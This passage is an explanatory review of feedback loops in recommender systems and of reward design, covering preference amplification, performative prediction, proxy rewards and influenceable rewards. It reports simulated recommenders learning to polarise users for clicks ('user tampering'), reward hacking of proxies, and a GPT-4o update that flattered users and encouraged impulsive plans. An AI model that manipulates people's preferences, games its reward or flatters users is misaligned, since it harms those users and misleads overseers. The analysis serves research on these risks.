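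Adding new items helped more. To rule out runaway interest in every case, the stock of items has to grow at least in proportion to time, since otherwise some item must keep being recommended forever. In the simulation, slower growth, from 100 to 600 items over 10,000 rounds, was enough to stop the runaway with random selection and one of the bandits. The other bandit needed five new items every round. The runaway never stopped with the two recommenders that had perfect knowledge, because they kept recommending the same items whatever else was available.

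Khritankov and Pilkevich (2021), in *Existence Conditions for Hidden Feedback Loops in Online Recommender Systems*, found a way out that needs no new items. They kept nearly the same user, but limited the step to positive values between 0 and 0.01. They first made the user's interest fluctuate at random around its average, and found that this slowed the runaway without preventing it. Then they let users lose interest. At each step, with probability *q*, interest falls to a fraction *s* of its current value plus a share of a starting value. Average interest now stays below

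average step × [1/((1 − *s*)*q*) − 1]

Average interest is limited because interest gains at most one step per showing and has only a limited number of showings before the next loss. If the average step is 0.005 and users lose an interest completely once in 100 showings, average interest stays below about 0.5, which corresponds to a click rate of 62%. If they lose it once in 1,000 showings, the limit is about 5, or a click rate above 99%, and forgetting hardly restrains the loop. Khritankov and Pilkevich leave the real rate of loss to future research, so their result gives a reason to measure it but doesn't show which case applies to real users.

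### An estimate that never catches up with the user

Neither model does much to account for similarity between items. In both, a click on a video about sourdough bread gives the system no information about the user's interest in rye bread, although most recommenders depend on that kind of inference. Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021), in *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, criticise Jiang and colleagues for this omission and for assuming that items keep appearing without modelling how the system selects them.

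Their own model uses matrix factorisation, a standard method that describes each user and each item with a short list of numbers. The score *s* of an item is the match between its list and the user's, and the system converts the score into a predicted probability of a like, σ(*s*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*s*)). The user's real probability differs a little from the prediction:

real probability = σ(*s*) + γ × α × 2.33*s*e^(−*s*²)

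Here γ, between 0 and 1, is the user's sensitivity to influence, and α keeps the result between 0 and 1. The last term is positive for items with positive scores and negative for the rest. It is largest for moderate scores, on the assumption that people with firm opinions change little.

For an item with a score of 1 and a user with γ = 0.5, the system predicts a 73% chance of a like, but the real chance is about 85%. Her likes show that the prediction was too low, so the system raises the score. But the real chance is always a little higher than the prediction, so the corrected prediction is also too low. The user and her record move further from where they started, even though each correction is reasonable.

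Kalimeris and colleagues prove that if the items vary along every dimension the system uses, the only record that updates leave unchanged is all zeros, which represents a user with no preferences. Any other record grows at every update. This growth never reverses, but it becomes extremely slow for strong opinions, because at a score of 3 the gap between real and predicted probability is only about 0.00002.

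Researchers simulated the feedback loop with 100,000 artificial items and with lists derived from real film and song ratings. Predicted probabilities moved toward 1 for items with positive scores and toward 0 for the others. The 5% of items that best matched the user's initial record eventually received nearly all the recommendations. This happened sooner when the system strongly favoured its top-scoring items.

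Another simulation included a rare type of item, representing objectionable content, and users whose initial records leaned toward it. The rare type's share of their recommendations kept rising even when it made up only 0.1% of the stock. Users responded to ordinary items that resembled the rare ones, and the system then moved on to recommending the rare ones. Removing most of the objectionable stock would therefore not protect the users most drawn to it. Making the system learn more slowly from each response reduced the narrowing, but it also makes past mistakes affect the system for longer, as described earlier.

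### Tastes that turn toward the recommendation

Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, treat taste as a direction with no strength. Both the user, *p*, and each item, *q*, are arrows of length 1, and the user likes an item if the angle between them is less than 90 degrees. After each recommendation, her arrow changes to

*p* + η(*p*·*q*)*q*

and the model then rescales it to length 1. The product *p*·*q* is the cosine of the angle, and η is the step size. She turns toward items she likes and away from items she dislikes, in proportion to how strongly she feels about them. Psychologists call this biased assimilation.

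If the system keeps showing one item that she likes, each showing divides the tangent of the angle by 1 + η. Suppose she starts at 80 degrees, so her liking for the item is 0.17 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. With η at 0.1, 30 showings reduce the angle to 18 degrees and raise her liking to 0.95.

This makes high ratings very easy to get. The system only has to find something a user slightly likes and repeat it, and its total shortfall from perfect ratings stays bounded however long it runs. Her satisfaction with her feed after a year is therefore poor evidence that the system learned what she liked at the beginning, since it could have reached the same ratings with many other items.

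People whose preferences start near the same item also lose their differences, which Dean and Morgenstern call mode collapse. Mode collapse doesn't necessarily mean polarisation. Earlier work with the same rule showed that a population splits into two opposite camps if everyone sees the same content, but with personalised feeds, the number of camps depends on how varied the items are and who receives which.

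They then asked how a recommender could avoid changing a user's tastes. One way is to show a suitable random mixture of items. If two items lie 30 degrees to either side of her original taste and the system shows each half the time, their pulls cancel on average and her taste stays near where it started. The items have to be close enough to her taste, because at 50 degrees the same mixture makes her original position unstable and she drifts toward a taste at right angles to it. Repeatedly showing only the item closest to her original taste doesn't work either, because she still turns toward that item.

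The guarantee also requires users to become less impressionable over time. If the step size of the preference update stays constant, each new item keeps shifting the user's preferences and they never fully settle. The system must also know her original taste, which it can infer only from her responses to recommendations that are changing that taste. Dean and Morgenstern give conditions under which the system can infer it.

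### When repeated retraining settles, and where

These models follow one user at a time. Platforms also retrain their prediction models on data from all their users, who have reacted to the previous version. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo et al., 2020) analyses this cycle for any predictor that influences what it predicts, including credit scores and traffic forecasts.

In the simplest case, a system predicts the average interest in a topic, θ, and shows more of the topic if the prediction is higher. Interest would be *a* without the system's influence, and each unit of predicted interest adds ε units of real interest. Retraining on the latest data then gives

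new θ = *a* + εθ

With *a* = 0.2 and ε = 0.5, predictions that start at 0.2 rise to 0.3, 0.35 and 0.375, and settle at 0.4. If ε is above 1, they grow without limit. This is the same equation that Jiang and colleagues use, with ε in place of 1 + *k*, but here it describes changes in a trained model and in the population behind its data.

The general condition for retraining to settle is

ε < γ/β

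where ε is now the most that the data can shift for a given change in the model. The other two numbers describe the loss, which is the error that training minimises. A large γ means that the loss rises steeply as the model moves away from its best fit (this γ has nothing to do with the user sensitivity above). A large β means that the slope of the loss can change quickly when the data or the model changes. In the one-topic example with squared error, both can be set to 1, so ε has to be below 1.

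If the condition holds, retraining converges to a single stable point, where the model is the best fit to the data it produces. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, emphasises that convergence is not guaranteed if any assumption fails. In one example from the original paper, retraining alternates between 1 and 0 forever. But *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) shows that retraining can converge even when the loss lacks the required shape, under slightly different assumptions about how the model changes the data.

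Kalimeris and colleagues point out that many real recommenders, including those based on matrix factorisation, fall outside the original conditions. Much of this literature also assumes that people react only to the current model, not to earlier ones. This assumption fits a driver checking today's traffic forecast better than a listener whose taste in music has developed over years.

Stability alone is also a weak reason to prefer a model. In the one-topic example, predictions at 0.4 are perfectly accurate, but the system created half of the user's interest. A stable model fits the preferences it has helped produce, and retraining never compares them with the preferences that a different model would have produced.

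The stable point can even be the worst available. Suppose a music service sets its emphasis on folk music, θ, anywhere from 0 to 1. Listeners' interest, *z*, then becomes 0.8θ, and the service's loss is ½θ² − *z*θ, so emphasizing folk lowers the loss only if listeners are interested enough. If the service starts at full emphasis, interest is 0.8. Retraining treats that interest as fixed and sets the emphasis to 0.8, which lowers interest to 0.64, and repeated retraining brings both toward zero. Each retraining reduces the loss on the latest data, but interest then falls, and the loss rises from −0.3 at full emphasis to 0 at no emphasis, the highest possible value.

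*Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proves that the gap between such a stable point and the best one can be arbitrarily large. In its example, the stable point is the worst one whenever ε is above γ/(2β), which is half the limit for convergence. Retraining therefore reliably settles on the worst model when ε is between that value and the limit. The distance between stable and optimal models is at most proportional to ε, so the danger is smaller when people's reactions are weak.

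A platform could try to find the model with the lowest loss after people have reacted to it, which researchers call the performatively optimal model. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) restates that such a model need not be stable, so the next retraining could undo it. A more serious problem for recommenders is that any reaction that lowers the loss counts in a model's favor, including people becoming easier to predict or to please. The folk music service, for example, would do best by creating as much interest as it could.

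### Why a long horizon rewards changing people

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, studied this incentive directly. Auto-induced distributional shift is their term for a change in the data that the algorithm itself causes. A recommender can improve its results as intended, by choosing better items for its users, or it can attract users who are easier to serve or alter its existing users to make them easier to serve. The incentive to attract or alter users in this way can stay hidden, meaning the system doesn't act on it, until a change in training brings it out.

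Their experiments used population-based training, in which several copies of a model learn in parallel and the better performers replace the worse. Even if each copy learns only from the next response, this selection compares results after users have reacted, so it can favour a copy that happened to change its users in a way that improved its results. Something similar could happen at a company that only uses rankings that optimise for the next response, but chooses between them by how many users are still active after three months. That choice can favour rankings for their effects on users over the whole three months.

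Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, trained a recommender with a long horizon using reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm learns by trial and error which actions bring the most total reward. They define user tampering as influencing a user's opinions to get more engagement later. A recommendation influences the user's hidden interests, which then affect her later clicks and the system's reward.

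Their simulated recommender makes 30 recommendations to each user, from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source, and gets one point per click. The five users differ in how likely they are to click on each source:

| User | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Moderate left | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Centrist | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Moderate right | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
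| Strong right | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, when a left-wing or right-wing user sees a post from the opposite side, her probability of clicking on her own side's posts is multiplied by a random factor that averages more than 1, up to a maximum probability of 0.75. They based this rule loosely on research in which exposure to opposing views made people more partisan.

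A simple calculation shows why a long horizon matters here. Suppose the factor is always 1.1. The moderate left user clicks on right-wing posts 10% of the time and left-wing posts 30% of the time, so showing her a right-wing post instead of a left-wing one loses 0.2 expected clicks. A myopic system that knew her tastes would never do it. But the right-wing post also raises her later clicks on left-wing posts from 30% to 33%, so seven left-wing posts make up the loss. Over 30 recommendations, a system that shows her only left-wing posts gets 9 clicks on average, while one that starts with ten right-wing posts and then switches to left-wing ones gets 16.

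The trained system learned a strategy of this kind. It showed left-wing users centrist and left-wing posts for roughly the first quarter of the session, which revealed their leaning. It then showed them mostly right-wing posts in the second quarter, although few users clicked on these, and mostly left-wing posts in the second half. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It went through the same stages with four users who were not included in its training.

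The centrist user serves as a partial control because no recommendation could polarise him. The system simply gave him content that suited his initial preferences, so the odd middle stage for the other users was probably not just a way of gathering information.

It is less clear how much the system gained from tampering. A crude policy that recommended the first ten posts at random and then stuck with the best source so far earned similar rewards. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying, since training repeatedly led to tampering even though a policy that didn't aim at it would have done about as well. But about a third of the crude policy's random posts came from the opposing side, so it polarised users too, which increased its rewards. Measuring the gain from tampering would require comparing the trained system with one trained on users whose opinions never change. The paper uses this comparison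 to define tampering, but its simulation results don't include it.

A myopic system has no incentive to change a user's preferences, but it can still change them by showing her what she likes most at the moment. In the simulation by Jiang and colleagues, the recommender that showed the five items the user currently liked most was myopic, while the one that picked her fastest-growing interests maximised long-term clicks. Both narrowed the user's interests, the second much faster.

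### Safe shifts and what they cost

If every recommender changes people somewhat, a designer needs a way to tell acceptable changes from unacceptable ones. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) list a few "safe shifts" that they trust and penalise a recommender for departing from them. They don't try to define harmful shifts.

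The first safe shift is no change from the user's initial preferences. The second is the change that would have occurred with random recommendations, which the paper calls natural preference shifts. The paper measures departure from a safe shift by how much the user would have valued the items she chose from the real feed with the safe preferences. If a man comes to love boxing clips because of his feed, but would have found them dull after a random feed, the difference counts against the recommender.

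The simulated users partly choose their own tastes, moving toward preferences that the feed will easily satisfy. The model represents tastes as directions on a circle. Users choose more predictably when their tastes are near two of these directions, so a recommender can get more engagement by shifting users toward them. The table gives the average totals for four recommenders, all trained directly on these users.

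| Recommender | Engagement | Value of the same items with initial preferences | Value with natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Myopic, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without a penalty, the long-horizon system got the most engagement and drove users' tastes into one small region. The items these users chose had negative value when measured by their natural preferences. The myopic system pushed users' tastes in the same direction, but less far.

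Carroll and colleagues say that the penalty slightly reduced engagement. It cut the long-horizon system's engagement by 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28, which few companies would consider slight. But the penalized system's engagement was only 8% lower than the ordinary myopic system's, and that may be the more relevant comparison for a platform that has not yet adopted a long horizon.

The last row is also odd in that the items suited the users' initial preferences (6.21) better than their current ones (5.28). The penalty rewards the system for matching initial preferences, so a user whose taste had changed for reasons unrelated to the system could keep getting items that suit her old taste.

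Natural shifts avoid part of this problem, but a random feed is not neutral either. It reflects whatever people upload, and in Jiang and colleagues' model of users it still drives interests to extremes, though slowly. In the earlier work that Dean and Morgenstern build on, showing everyone the same randomly chosen content splits the population into two camps. In these models, a recommender that kept tastes close to the "natural" ones would keep them close to polarised.

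A real platform can't observe users' preferences directly, as researchers can in these simulations. Carroll and colleagues therefore also trained a neural network to predict, before a new recommender's release, how it would change users' preferences. The training data were 7,500 records of simulated users, each covering ten interactions with older recommenders. The network had no access to the rules that governed the users' preferences, but it did have the rule by which they chose items from a list, which a real platform would have to guess.

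A long-horizon system trained on this network's predictions achieved an engagement of 6.40 without the penalty and 5.48 with it, a loss of 14%. The network ranked the penalised and unpenalised systems correctly, but it overestimated the one that changed people most. It estimated the value of that system's items under natural preferences at +2.05, when the true value was −1.09. A designer who used the network to decide whether the system was acceptable, rather than which of two was better, would have got the wrong answer.

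### Is the result built into the simulated user?

The objection that all these models assume their conclusions is largely right about whether users' preferences become ever more extreme. If researchers program users to become more extreme, the simulation will show that result. One can check how much the result depends on the main assumption in each model by reversing it.

| Model | Assumption about people | Result of the opposite assumption |
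|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | Strong interest grows with exposure | Interest returns to a balance point |
| Kalimeris and colleagues | People like high-scoring items more than predicted | Scores shrink toward zero |
| Dean and Morgenstern | Taste turns toward liked items | Taste turns away until the user is indifferent |
| Kasirzadeh and Evans | Opposing posts strengthen partisanship | Opposing posts only lose clicks |

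The opposite assumptions are plausible. Dean and Morgenstern cite evidence that users tire quickly of very similar recommendations, which would produce a self-correcting loop. In Khritankov and Pilkevich's model, an occasional loss of interest was enough to limit a runaway that was otherwise certain. Carroll and colleagues say they chose their set-up so that a long-horizon system would act on its incentive to change preferences.

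The sizes of the effects are also assumptions. None of these papers uses data from real people to estimate how much one showing changes a person's preferences, so "430 showings" or "the second quarter of the session" can't be converted into days on an actual platform.

Other results don't follow so directly from the assumptions. Kasirzadeh and Evans set up their simulation so that tampering would increase the recommender's reward, but they didn't program the recommender to tamper. It had only counts of posts and clicks, with no description of anyone's politics, and it still learned to identify a user's side, show her posts from the other side and then switch back. If real users react similarly, a system could learn to tamper even if its engineers didn't intend it or know it was possible. The finding that small errors can speed up a runaway also surprised the researchers who built that model.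 The proof that retraining can settle on the worst model doesn't require people to become more extreme, since in the folk music example their interest fades.

The objection is also weaker against induced shifts than against runaway ones. In the first equation, the loop is stable if *k* is −0.1. If *b* is 0.2, a user whose interest starts at 0, where she clicks half the time, settles at 2, where she clicks 88% of the time. A platform that looked only for growing extremes would find nothing wrong, even though the recommendations have given her a taste she didn't have before.

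## Recommender weights compared with reward design in reinforcement learning

Kasirzadeh and Evans trained their simulated recommender with reinforcement learning. Researchers in that field have studied badly chosen rewards since at least the 1990s, mostly with games, robots and mathematical models. Many of their results apply to feeds, but a bad reward is harder to notice and undo in a feed than in a game.

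Zhao, Xia and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Search, Recommendation, and Online Advertising*, describe recommendation in the field's four basic terms. The state is what the system knows about the situation, such as the user's browsing history. The action is the item it shows. The reward is a number it receives afterwards, for example 1 for a click. The policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Training adjusts the policy to increase the total

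*r*₁ + γ*r*₂ + γ²*r*₃ + …

where *r*₁ is the next reward, *r*₂ the one after it, and so on. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets the horizon. With γ at 0, the system is myopic. With γ at 0.9, a click ten recommendations from now counts about a third as much as an immediate one.

### Where the reward enters

X uses its action weights to rank posts, not to train the prediction model. If staff double the reply weight, the order of posts changes at once and the model stays the same. In reinforcement learning, the reward is used to train the policy, so a new reward has no effect until further training changes the policy.

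A ranker with fixed weights can exploit a flawed reward by picking the highest-scoring posts available, including some whose scores overstate their worth. A trained policy can also find sequences of actions that increase its total reward, such as giving up clicks now to get more later.

The difference is smaller if staff tune the weights by trial and error. *Choosing the Right Weights* (Milli, Pierson and Garg, 2023) reports that employees typically choose weights using A/B tests (live comparisons between randomly chosen groups of users), user surveys and their own judgement. If they keep whichever weights score best in the tests, the company is running a slow kind of reinforcement learning.

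| | Program trained in a game | Ranker with fixed weights | Recommender trained by reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the reward? | Researchers | Product staff and engineers | Product staff and engineers |
| When does it change? | Usually between training runs | Whenever staff edit the weights | When staff change it and train again |
| Can a trial restart from the same point? | Yes | No | No |
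| Can the system alter the source of the reward? | Usually only through a fault in the game | Yes, as a side effect of what it shows | Yes, and training can favour doing so |

### YouTube's recommender and the problem of old logs

YouTube is the standard example of a platform that used reinforcement learning on real users. *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Minmin Chen et al., 2019) describes its system. REINFORCE is a simple learning algorithm that makes each recommendation more likely in proportion to the reward that followed it.

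The basic REINFORCE algorithm assumes that its training data came from the policy being trained. A game-playing program can meet this condition by playing more games. To do the same, a platform would have to show real users the choices of a half-trained system, so it trains on logs from an older policy instead. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) describes a newer recommender with the same restriction.

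The remedy is a version of the propensity weighting described earlier. If the new policy would show a video 5% of the time and the old one showed it 1% of the time, each reward for that video counts five times. The ratios multiply over a whole session. Ten recommendations with a ratio of 2 each give the session a weight of 1,024, so one unusual session can dominate the training.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes two simulations that show what the YouTube corrections do. The first has ten items with rewards from 1 to 10, and an old policy that shows the worst item most and the best one least. Without correction, the new policy shows each item in proportion to its reward times its old frequency, so it favours items with middling rewards and shows the best one less than 5% of the time. With the correction, the new policy finds the best item.

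In the second simulation, one item has a reward of 10, another 9, and the rest 1. The ordinary correction makes the policy show only the top item, which is a poor result for a page with room for several videos. The "top-K" correction, designed for choosing several items at once, keeps a split of roughly 60 to 40 between the two good items.

YouTube also tested the corrections on live traffic. Each improved version became the baseline for the next test, so their gains can't simply be added. Both corrections make the system better at finding what earns the most reward, which helps users only to the extent that the reward reflects what they value.

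### When is a proxy safe to maximise?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give the formal definition of reward hacking mentioned at the start. They compare a proxy reward with the true reward, meaning what the designer actually wants. The pair is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

*J*proxy(π) < *J*proxy(π′) and *J*true(π) > *J*true(π′)

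where *J* is the expected total reward. In words, it is possible to switch policies in a way that raises the proxy and lowers the true reward.

Even a proxy that puts every post in the right order can fail this test. Suppose a feed has three kinds of post:

| Post | True value | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| News from a friend | 10 | 10 |
| Joke | 4 | 8 |
| Quarrel | 0 | 0 |

A feed that is half friends' news and half quarrels has an average true value of 5 and an average proxy reward of 5. A feed of only jokes has a true value of 4 and a proxy reward of 8. Moving from the mixed feed to the jokes therefore raises the proxy reward by 3 but lowers the true value by 1. If the supply of friends' news were unlimited, the system would show only that, which is best by both measures. Because the supply is limited, the system has to fill the remaining places with other content, and the exaggerated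 reward for jokes affects what it chooses.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this is nearly unavoidable. If a system can choose any policy, including random mixtures, a proxy is unhackable only if it gives every policy the same reward, which makes it useless, or ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does. In the example, with the other two posts at 10 and 0, the joke would need a proxy reward of exactly 4. The problem remains even if the choice is limited to policies that score close to the proxy's maximum, or to those that rarely choose at random.

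The result is different when the set of policies is finite. If the policies in the set lead to different behaviour, there is always a useful proxy that is unhackable even though it doesn't rank them exactly as the true reward does. For example, the proxy in the table would be safe if the platform could only choose between three feeds, each with a single kind of post. A company that picks from five tested settings is also choosing from a finite set, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that its proxy is one of the safe ones.

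A score can also be hackable without being hacked in practice. Skalse and colleagues call their own definition arguably too strict, because it counts a pair of policies even if no realistic training process would move from one to the other. They cite experiments by Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, who deliberately built flawed proxies for several environments and found hacking in five of nine cases. Practically every feed's score will be provably hackable. Such a proof is a reason to check the feed's results against some other measure, but it gives little indication of how much damage to expect.

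### What happens to the things a score leaves out

The simplest flaw in a proxy is that it omits something its designers value. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives the example of a recommender whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The true value is the sum of the four. Because users' attention and screen space are limited, the paper caps the sum of the squares of the four amounts at 100. The designers can measure the first two and include only those in the proxy.

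Suppose, with invented starting numbers, that a chronological feed scores 1 on each measured quantity and 7 on each unmeasured one. As the system improves its proxy, the totals change as follows:

| Revenue and engagement quality (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Raising the proxy helps at first. Anyone who compared it with a careful survey at that stage would find that the two rose together and might conclude that the proxy was sound. Later, raising it does harm, even though its formula has not changed.

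Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if such a process settles, every omitted quantity ends at its minimum. They also prove that the true value can fall without limit if pushing any quantity far enough becomes either impossible or not worthwhile, and if at least one omitted quantity can fall far enough. In the table, the loss is modest because nothing can go below zero. Diversity has a similar floor, since a feed can't be less varied than one type of post repeated, but the floor for a community's well-being is less obvious.

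The model also assumes that more of one thing eventually means less of another. A badly designed feed may at first have room to improve on all four counts, and the theorem gives no estimate of how long such improvement can continue.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's remedy is to keep changing the proxy so that it always rewards the quantities that add the most value for the attention they use. In the starting feed, attention moved to revenue adds seven times as much value as the same attention spent on diversity. Once all four quantities reach 5, this advantage is gone and the designers should stop. They prove that repeated updates of this kind give steady improvement if the system doesn't waste attention and changes the feed slowly enough for people to react.

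This is a clear argument against a fixed rule, but the remedy is hard to apply. The designers left well-being out because they couldn't measure it, and the remedy requires them to know how much a little more of it would be worth. Knowing which quantities currently matter most would be enough, but even that requires some information about well-being.

### Why a bonus for each reply changes the goal

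Designers in reinforcement learning often add small bonuses for progress, because a system that gets a reward only at the end of a long task learns slowly. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which bonuses are harmless. A designer first gives every state *s* a number, its potential Φ(*s*), for how promising that state is. The bonus for moving from *s* to the next state *s*′ is then

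γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

The system gains reward when it enters a promising state and loses reward when it leaves. Over a whole run, each potential after the first is added once and subtracted once, so these cancel. The remaining term depends only on the starting point, which is the same for every policy, so the best policy doesn't change. Ng, Harada and Russell also showed that no other form of bonus is guaranteed to preserve the best policy in every environment.

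A fixed bonus for each reply doesn't have this form, because the system never subtracts the bonus later. Suppose a calm session is worth 10 to a user and draws one reply, while a quarrelsome one is worth 4 and draws three. With a bonus of 5 per reply, the calm session scores 15 and the quarrelsome one scores 19.

A potential-based version could set the potential at 5 while the user is in a conversation and 0 otherwise. With γ at 1, the system gains 5 when she joins a conversation and loses 5 when she leaves it. The net bonus is then zero in both sessions, and the calm one still scores higher, 10 to 4. Skalse and colleagues mention a boat-racing program that had no such deduction and circled to collect power-ups instead of following the track.

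Potential-based bonuses can't change the order in which a myopic system ranks posts. With γ at 0, the bonus becomes −Φ(*s*), which is the same whatever the system shows next. Any reply weight that does change the order is therefore part of the goal. That is fine if replies are valuable in themselves, but a platform can't defend the weight as merely helping the system pursue a different goal.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows that such a bonus can dominate even when it is small. In its main example, a system earns a very large reward for reaching a final goal, but then has to spend a long time in an ordinary state before it can reach the goal again. An intermediate state on the way to the goal should earn nothing. If the proxy gives that state even a small reward, the system maximizes its proxy reward by staying there.

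A feed's final goal might be a good conversation, worth 100 points, that takes 50 showings to bring about, or an average of 2 points per showing. A feed that draws a reply worth 5 points at every showing earns more than twice as much without ever producing a good conversation. People reply less often than this, but the comparison depends only on the average reward per showing, so small bonuses can add up to more than a large one if they are frequent enough.

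### Choosing weights by value, noise and manipulation

Even if nearly every set of weights is hackable, designers still have to choose one. Milli and colleagues analyse this choice in a model with one user and two producers who compete for the top place. One producer's item is more valuable to the user. The system predicts several user actions for each item, and each prediction combines the item's value, the user's tendency to take that action for other reasons, the producer's efforts to provoke it, and random error.

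They call an action value-faithful if users take it more often on the better item. A like is more value-faithful than a click, for example, because people click on bad items as well as good ones. The weights that most often put the better item first follow a simple rule:

weight ∝ value-faithfulness / variance of the prediction error

Suppose people tap "worth my time" 4 percentage points more often on the better item, and "like" 2 points more often. If the prediction errors have variances of 4 and 1 respectively, dividing each difference by its variance gives "worth my time" a weight of 4/4 = 1 and "like" a weight of 2/1 = 2. "Worth my time" is the better signal of value, but it gets half the weight because the system predicts it less reliably. If more data reduced its error variance to 1, its weight should rise to 4, twice that of "like". A fixed weight is therefore right only for a particular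 amount of data, even if users and their tastes never change.

The rule can also help interpret the weights that X published. Suppose users report 8 in 100,000 showings of the worse item and 2 in 100,000 of the better one, and like 4% of showings of the worse item and 6% of the better one. If the variance of each prediction is roughly proportional to how common the action is, the rule makes the penalty for a report about three times the weight of a like. X's ratio in August was 468. Some of the gap may arise because the model ignores how bad the worse item is. In the model, the user's utility depends only on which item comes first, so showing a threat first reduces utility no more than showing a dull holiday photo first.

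Producers respond to weights by putting effort into high-weight actions that are easy to provoke. In the model, both producers make the same effort, so their efforts cancel and the better item comes first as often as it would without them. The best weights for users therefore don't depend on how easy an action is to manipulate. Producers would be better off with more weight on actions that are hard to manipulate, since they would waste less effort keeping up with each other.

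The cancellation depends on both producers finding it equally easy to provoke replies. If one is a professional operation that can do so more easily, it will put in more effort than the other and rise in the ranking, and users then have reason to care about manipulation too. Milli and colleagues point out that their result would change if a producer's effort also improved the content.

They tested the rule on data about roughly 70 million links shared on Facebook, using six reactions. They took the "love" reaction as the standard of value and measured every other reaction's value-faithfulness by its correlation with "love". They used each month's data from 2017 to set the weights for ranking the next month's links. The rule's weights produced more value than weights based on value-faithfulness alone, and more than Facebook's own weights, which gave every reaction except the like five times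 a like's weight. The top links also contained less misinformation and came from better-quality sites.

The gain in value was partly to be expected, because Facebook's weights were never meant to maximise a value defined by the "love" reaction. The comparison with the weights that ignored noise is fairer, since both sets used the same definition of value. The improvement in link quality is more informative still, because the calculation didn't include it. But no user saw these rankings, so the test can't show how users or producers would have reacted.

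### Rewards that come from people the system can change

So far we have assumed that the true reward stays the same while the system optimizes a poor proxy for it. This is reasonable in a game, where the score comes from a counter that the program normally can't alter. But a feed's reward comes from a person's reactions, and the feed can change that person.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) extends the standard mathematics to cover this. It adds a variable, θ, for the user's current preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each value of θ has its own reward function, and the system's actions can change θ. The same recommendation can then be good by the user's old preferences and bad by the new ones.

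In Carroll and colleagues' main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. At first he rates the conspiracy content at −100, but seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates it at +100. A system that adds up his reactions as they happen gets −100 for the first showing and +100 for each one after that, so its best policy over any horizon longer than two steps is to convert him. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommenders trained by reinforcement learning implicitly maximize the same kind of sum, since they add up clicks and similar responses, each of which reflects the user's preferences at that moment.

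A shorter horizon removes some of these incentives but creates others. Clickbait attracts clicks immediately but reduces trust later, so a myopic system will always choose it, while a system with a longer horizon can learn to avoid it. According to Carroll and colleagues, this was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. But they also prove, for a simple case with one irreversible change of preferences, that a sufficiently long horizon always makes it optimal to change the user's preferences if the changed user yields a higher average reward in the long run. Lengthening the horizon to get rid of clickbait may therefore create an incentive to change users' preferences.

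They then compare eight answers to the question of whose judgement should count:

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The user's at each moment | Favours making him easier to please |
| Final reward | The user's at the end | Ignores all his earlier objections |
| Initial reward | The user's at the start | Can hold him to old preferences |
| Natural shifts | The user's as he would have become without the system | Gives up on helping him do better than that |
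| Constrained real-time | The user's at each moment, if the system leaves his development unchanged | May permit almost nothing |
| Myopic | The user's now, ignoring the future | Still allows clickbait |
| Privileged | That of one version the designers choose | Somebody has to justify the choice |
| Unambiguous benefit | Every version he could become | May permit only inaction |

The man from the first section became a boxing fan. Real-time reward counts his new enthusiasm as a success. Under initial reward, the system would keep offering him what he liked before, even if he is glad of the change. The penalty in the earlier simulations used natural shifts, so the comparison would be with what he would have liked without the feed.

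Relying on a person's initial preferences doesn't even reliably prevent a system from influencing them. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life. A system that serves his initial ambition encourages him to become a poet, which changes his preferences and leaves him miserable.

Reward values alone can't determine which influence is acceptable. A listener who dislikes difficult music at first and later loves it can have exactly the same rewards, −100 and then +100, as the user in the conspiracy theory example. Many people would call the conspiracy theory case manipulation and the music case education. Better data wouldn't resolve the disagreement, because the model already assumes that designers know every version of the user's preferences and how each arises.

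The most cautious answer, in the last row, requires every version of the user to be at least as well off as if the system did nothing. In Bob's case, that means never showing him the content. It's also unclear what doing nothing means for a feed, since even a random feed changed users' preferences in the earlier models.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The closest parallel outside recommenders is an update that OpenAI released on 24 and 25 April 2025 to GPT-4o, one of the language models used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, agreed with their doubts and encouraged their anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began to withdraw it on 28 April.

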